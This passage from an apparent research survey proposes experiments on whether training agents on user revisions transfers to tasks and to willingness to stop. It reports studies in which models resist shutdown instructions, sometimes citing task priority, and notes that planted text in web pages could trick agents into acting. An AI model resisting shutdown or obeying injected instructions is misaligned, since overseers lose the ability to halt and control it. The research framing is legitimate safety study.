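| Summaries, no additional objectives | 33.7 | 82.6 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| Full method | 36.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 64.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on these dialogues barely changed the average score. The full method did better, but its ten-point gain on airline tasks amounts to five more tasks completed out of 50. Training with RLSTA on maths problems that users corrected partway through also improved results on coding problems that users disclosed in stages, but it brought little benefit on these agentic tasks.

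Every model in the table had already been trained to imitate dialogues with revisions, so the comparison can't show what the revisions contributed. The user modified a task in only 258 of the 5,639 multi-turn dialogues, and in only three did the user interrupt after a tool returned a result but before the agent replied. The training data included other tasks from τ²-bench, which makes the airline and retail results weaker evidence of transfer. The tools returned invented results, so the agent never made a payment it couldn't reverse.

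Research on changes in the environment, rather than in the user's request, gives some reason to expect that targeted practice would help. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies command-line agents when a change in the environment defeats their usual approach. Training with GRPO on ordinary tasks improved performance both with and without such changes but didn't narrow the gap between the two. Training that included changes did narrow it. On another benchmark, success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0% at best, so the benefit transferred only slightly. However, the goal stays the same in these tasks, so the training doesn't teach an agent to abandon a goal when the user revises the request.

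### A matched experiment

Researchers could extend the comparison suggested earlier to agents to find out what practice with revisions adds. They would train one copy of a model with users who revise their requests and another with users who only disclose details. The tasks, rewards, final requests and number of turns would have to match, and each copy would need several training runs because results vary from run to run.

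The two copies would then face four tests, one for each kind of transfer:

| Test | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Web tasks with unfamiliar tools, such as those in *DynaRev* | Whether the skill extends beyond the training tasks |
| Messages that arrive during the work, some after a non-refundable payment | Whether the agent stops to warn the user or pays twice |
| A simulator from another developer, with different wording | Whether the agent learned the revision or only its phrasing |
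| People who can change their minds for their own reasons | Whether real users benefit |

The payment test would need new software as well as new tasks. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that existing agent frameworks don't let an agent take in a user's revisions while it works, and that earlier planning methods don't account for whether an action can be undone.

Drift-Bench++ includes three useful measures. "Post-shift success" is the share of tasks solved when the revision changes the right answer. "Reaction" is the time an agent takes after the revision to complete the task, counting only successes. "Staleness" is the share of failures in which the final answer would have satisfied the old request. Zhang and colleagues point out that reaction can mislead on its own, because an agent may solve a few easy tasks quickly and fail the rest.

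Suppose agents A and B each fail 40 of 100 revised tasks. If 30 of A's failures fit the old request but only five of B's do, staleness is 75% for A and 12.5% for B. Agent A is anchored to the old request. Agent B may be poor at the task or may be over-updating, for instance by booking in Porto without breakfast, and the three measures don't distinguish between these. The experiment would therefore also have to measure persistence by checking each condition the user left unchanged.

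The comparison would need more tasks than current benchmarks contain. Each copy of the model would have to attempt almost 390 independent tasks for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, and *DynaRev* has 181. Giving both copies the same tasks would lower the number required.

### Does practice with revisions make a model more willing to stop?

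A model that readily switches from Lisbon to Porto when a user revises a request might also be more willing to stop a task when an authorised person tells it to. If so, training on ordinary revisions would also make agents easier to control. No study appears to have tested this directly.

There are two good reasons to think this responsiveness might transfer to agentic tasks. First, stopping and revising both require the model to drop a plan partway through. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into existing agent benchmarks, finds that agents' stated reasons for carrying on include prioritizing the task. Frequent revisions would reward a model for treating its current task as provisional. Second, revisions would teach the model that the first request may not be what the user finally wants. In the off-switch game, that kind of uncertainty gives a robot reason to defer.

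The main reason to doubt that responsiveness transfers is that a reward for completed tasks gives the assistant nothing for stopping. If the user changes a booking to Porto, the assistant can still earn the reward by finishing the new booking, but if the user says "stop", there is nothing left to finish. Training on revisions could therefore teach a model to change its plan without teaching it to stop.

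Evidence from related behaviour supports this doubt. Li and colleagues' model got better at abstaining when information was missing only if some training conversations rewarded it for doing so. In *MUA-RL*, which rewarded agents only for completing tasks, agents handed customers over to a human less often as training went on. This may be because they had become more capable, but the reward would also discourage justified handovers.

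Revisions and requests to stop also call for different actions. A revision often requires more work, such as cancelling one room and booking another. An agent that has learned to respond this way might, when told to "stop", cancel the Lisbon booking before stopping, even though the person wanted it to change nothing further.

An agent also has to consider who sent a stop instruction. A revision normally comes from the user in the conversation, while a shutdown request may come from an operator, or from an attacker who has planted text in a web page. *ShutdownMod* therefore gives agents a way to verify the request before they decide whether to comply. A model trained to accept every change of plan might over-update by obeying the planted text too.

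A model's response to shutdown also doesn't depend only on how clearly someone states the rule. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, which has higher authority, than when it was in the user's message. The opposite result would be more likely if willingness to stop were just part of a general readiness to follow instructions. These experiments are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use because they used artificial dilemmas and models often suspected a test.

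Revisions alone seem unlikely to be enough. The matched experiment could settle the question if it added a third copy of the model, whose simulated users sometimes tell it to stop and whose reward then depends on stopping at once. All three copies would face verified shutdown requests, and fake ones hidden in tool outputs, during tasks they hadn't trained on. If the copy trained on revisions obeyed more of the verified requests than the copy trained on disclosures, but no more of the fake ones, ordinary revisions would have taught it something about stopping. The third copy would show how much more a model could learn from practicing stopping directly.
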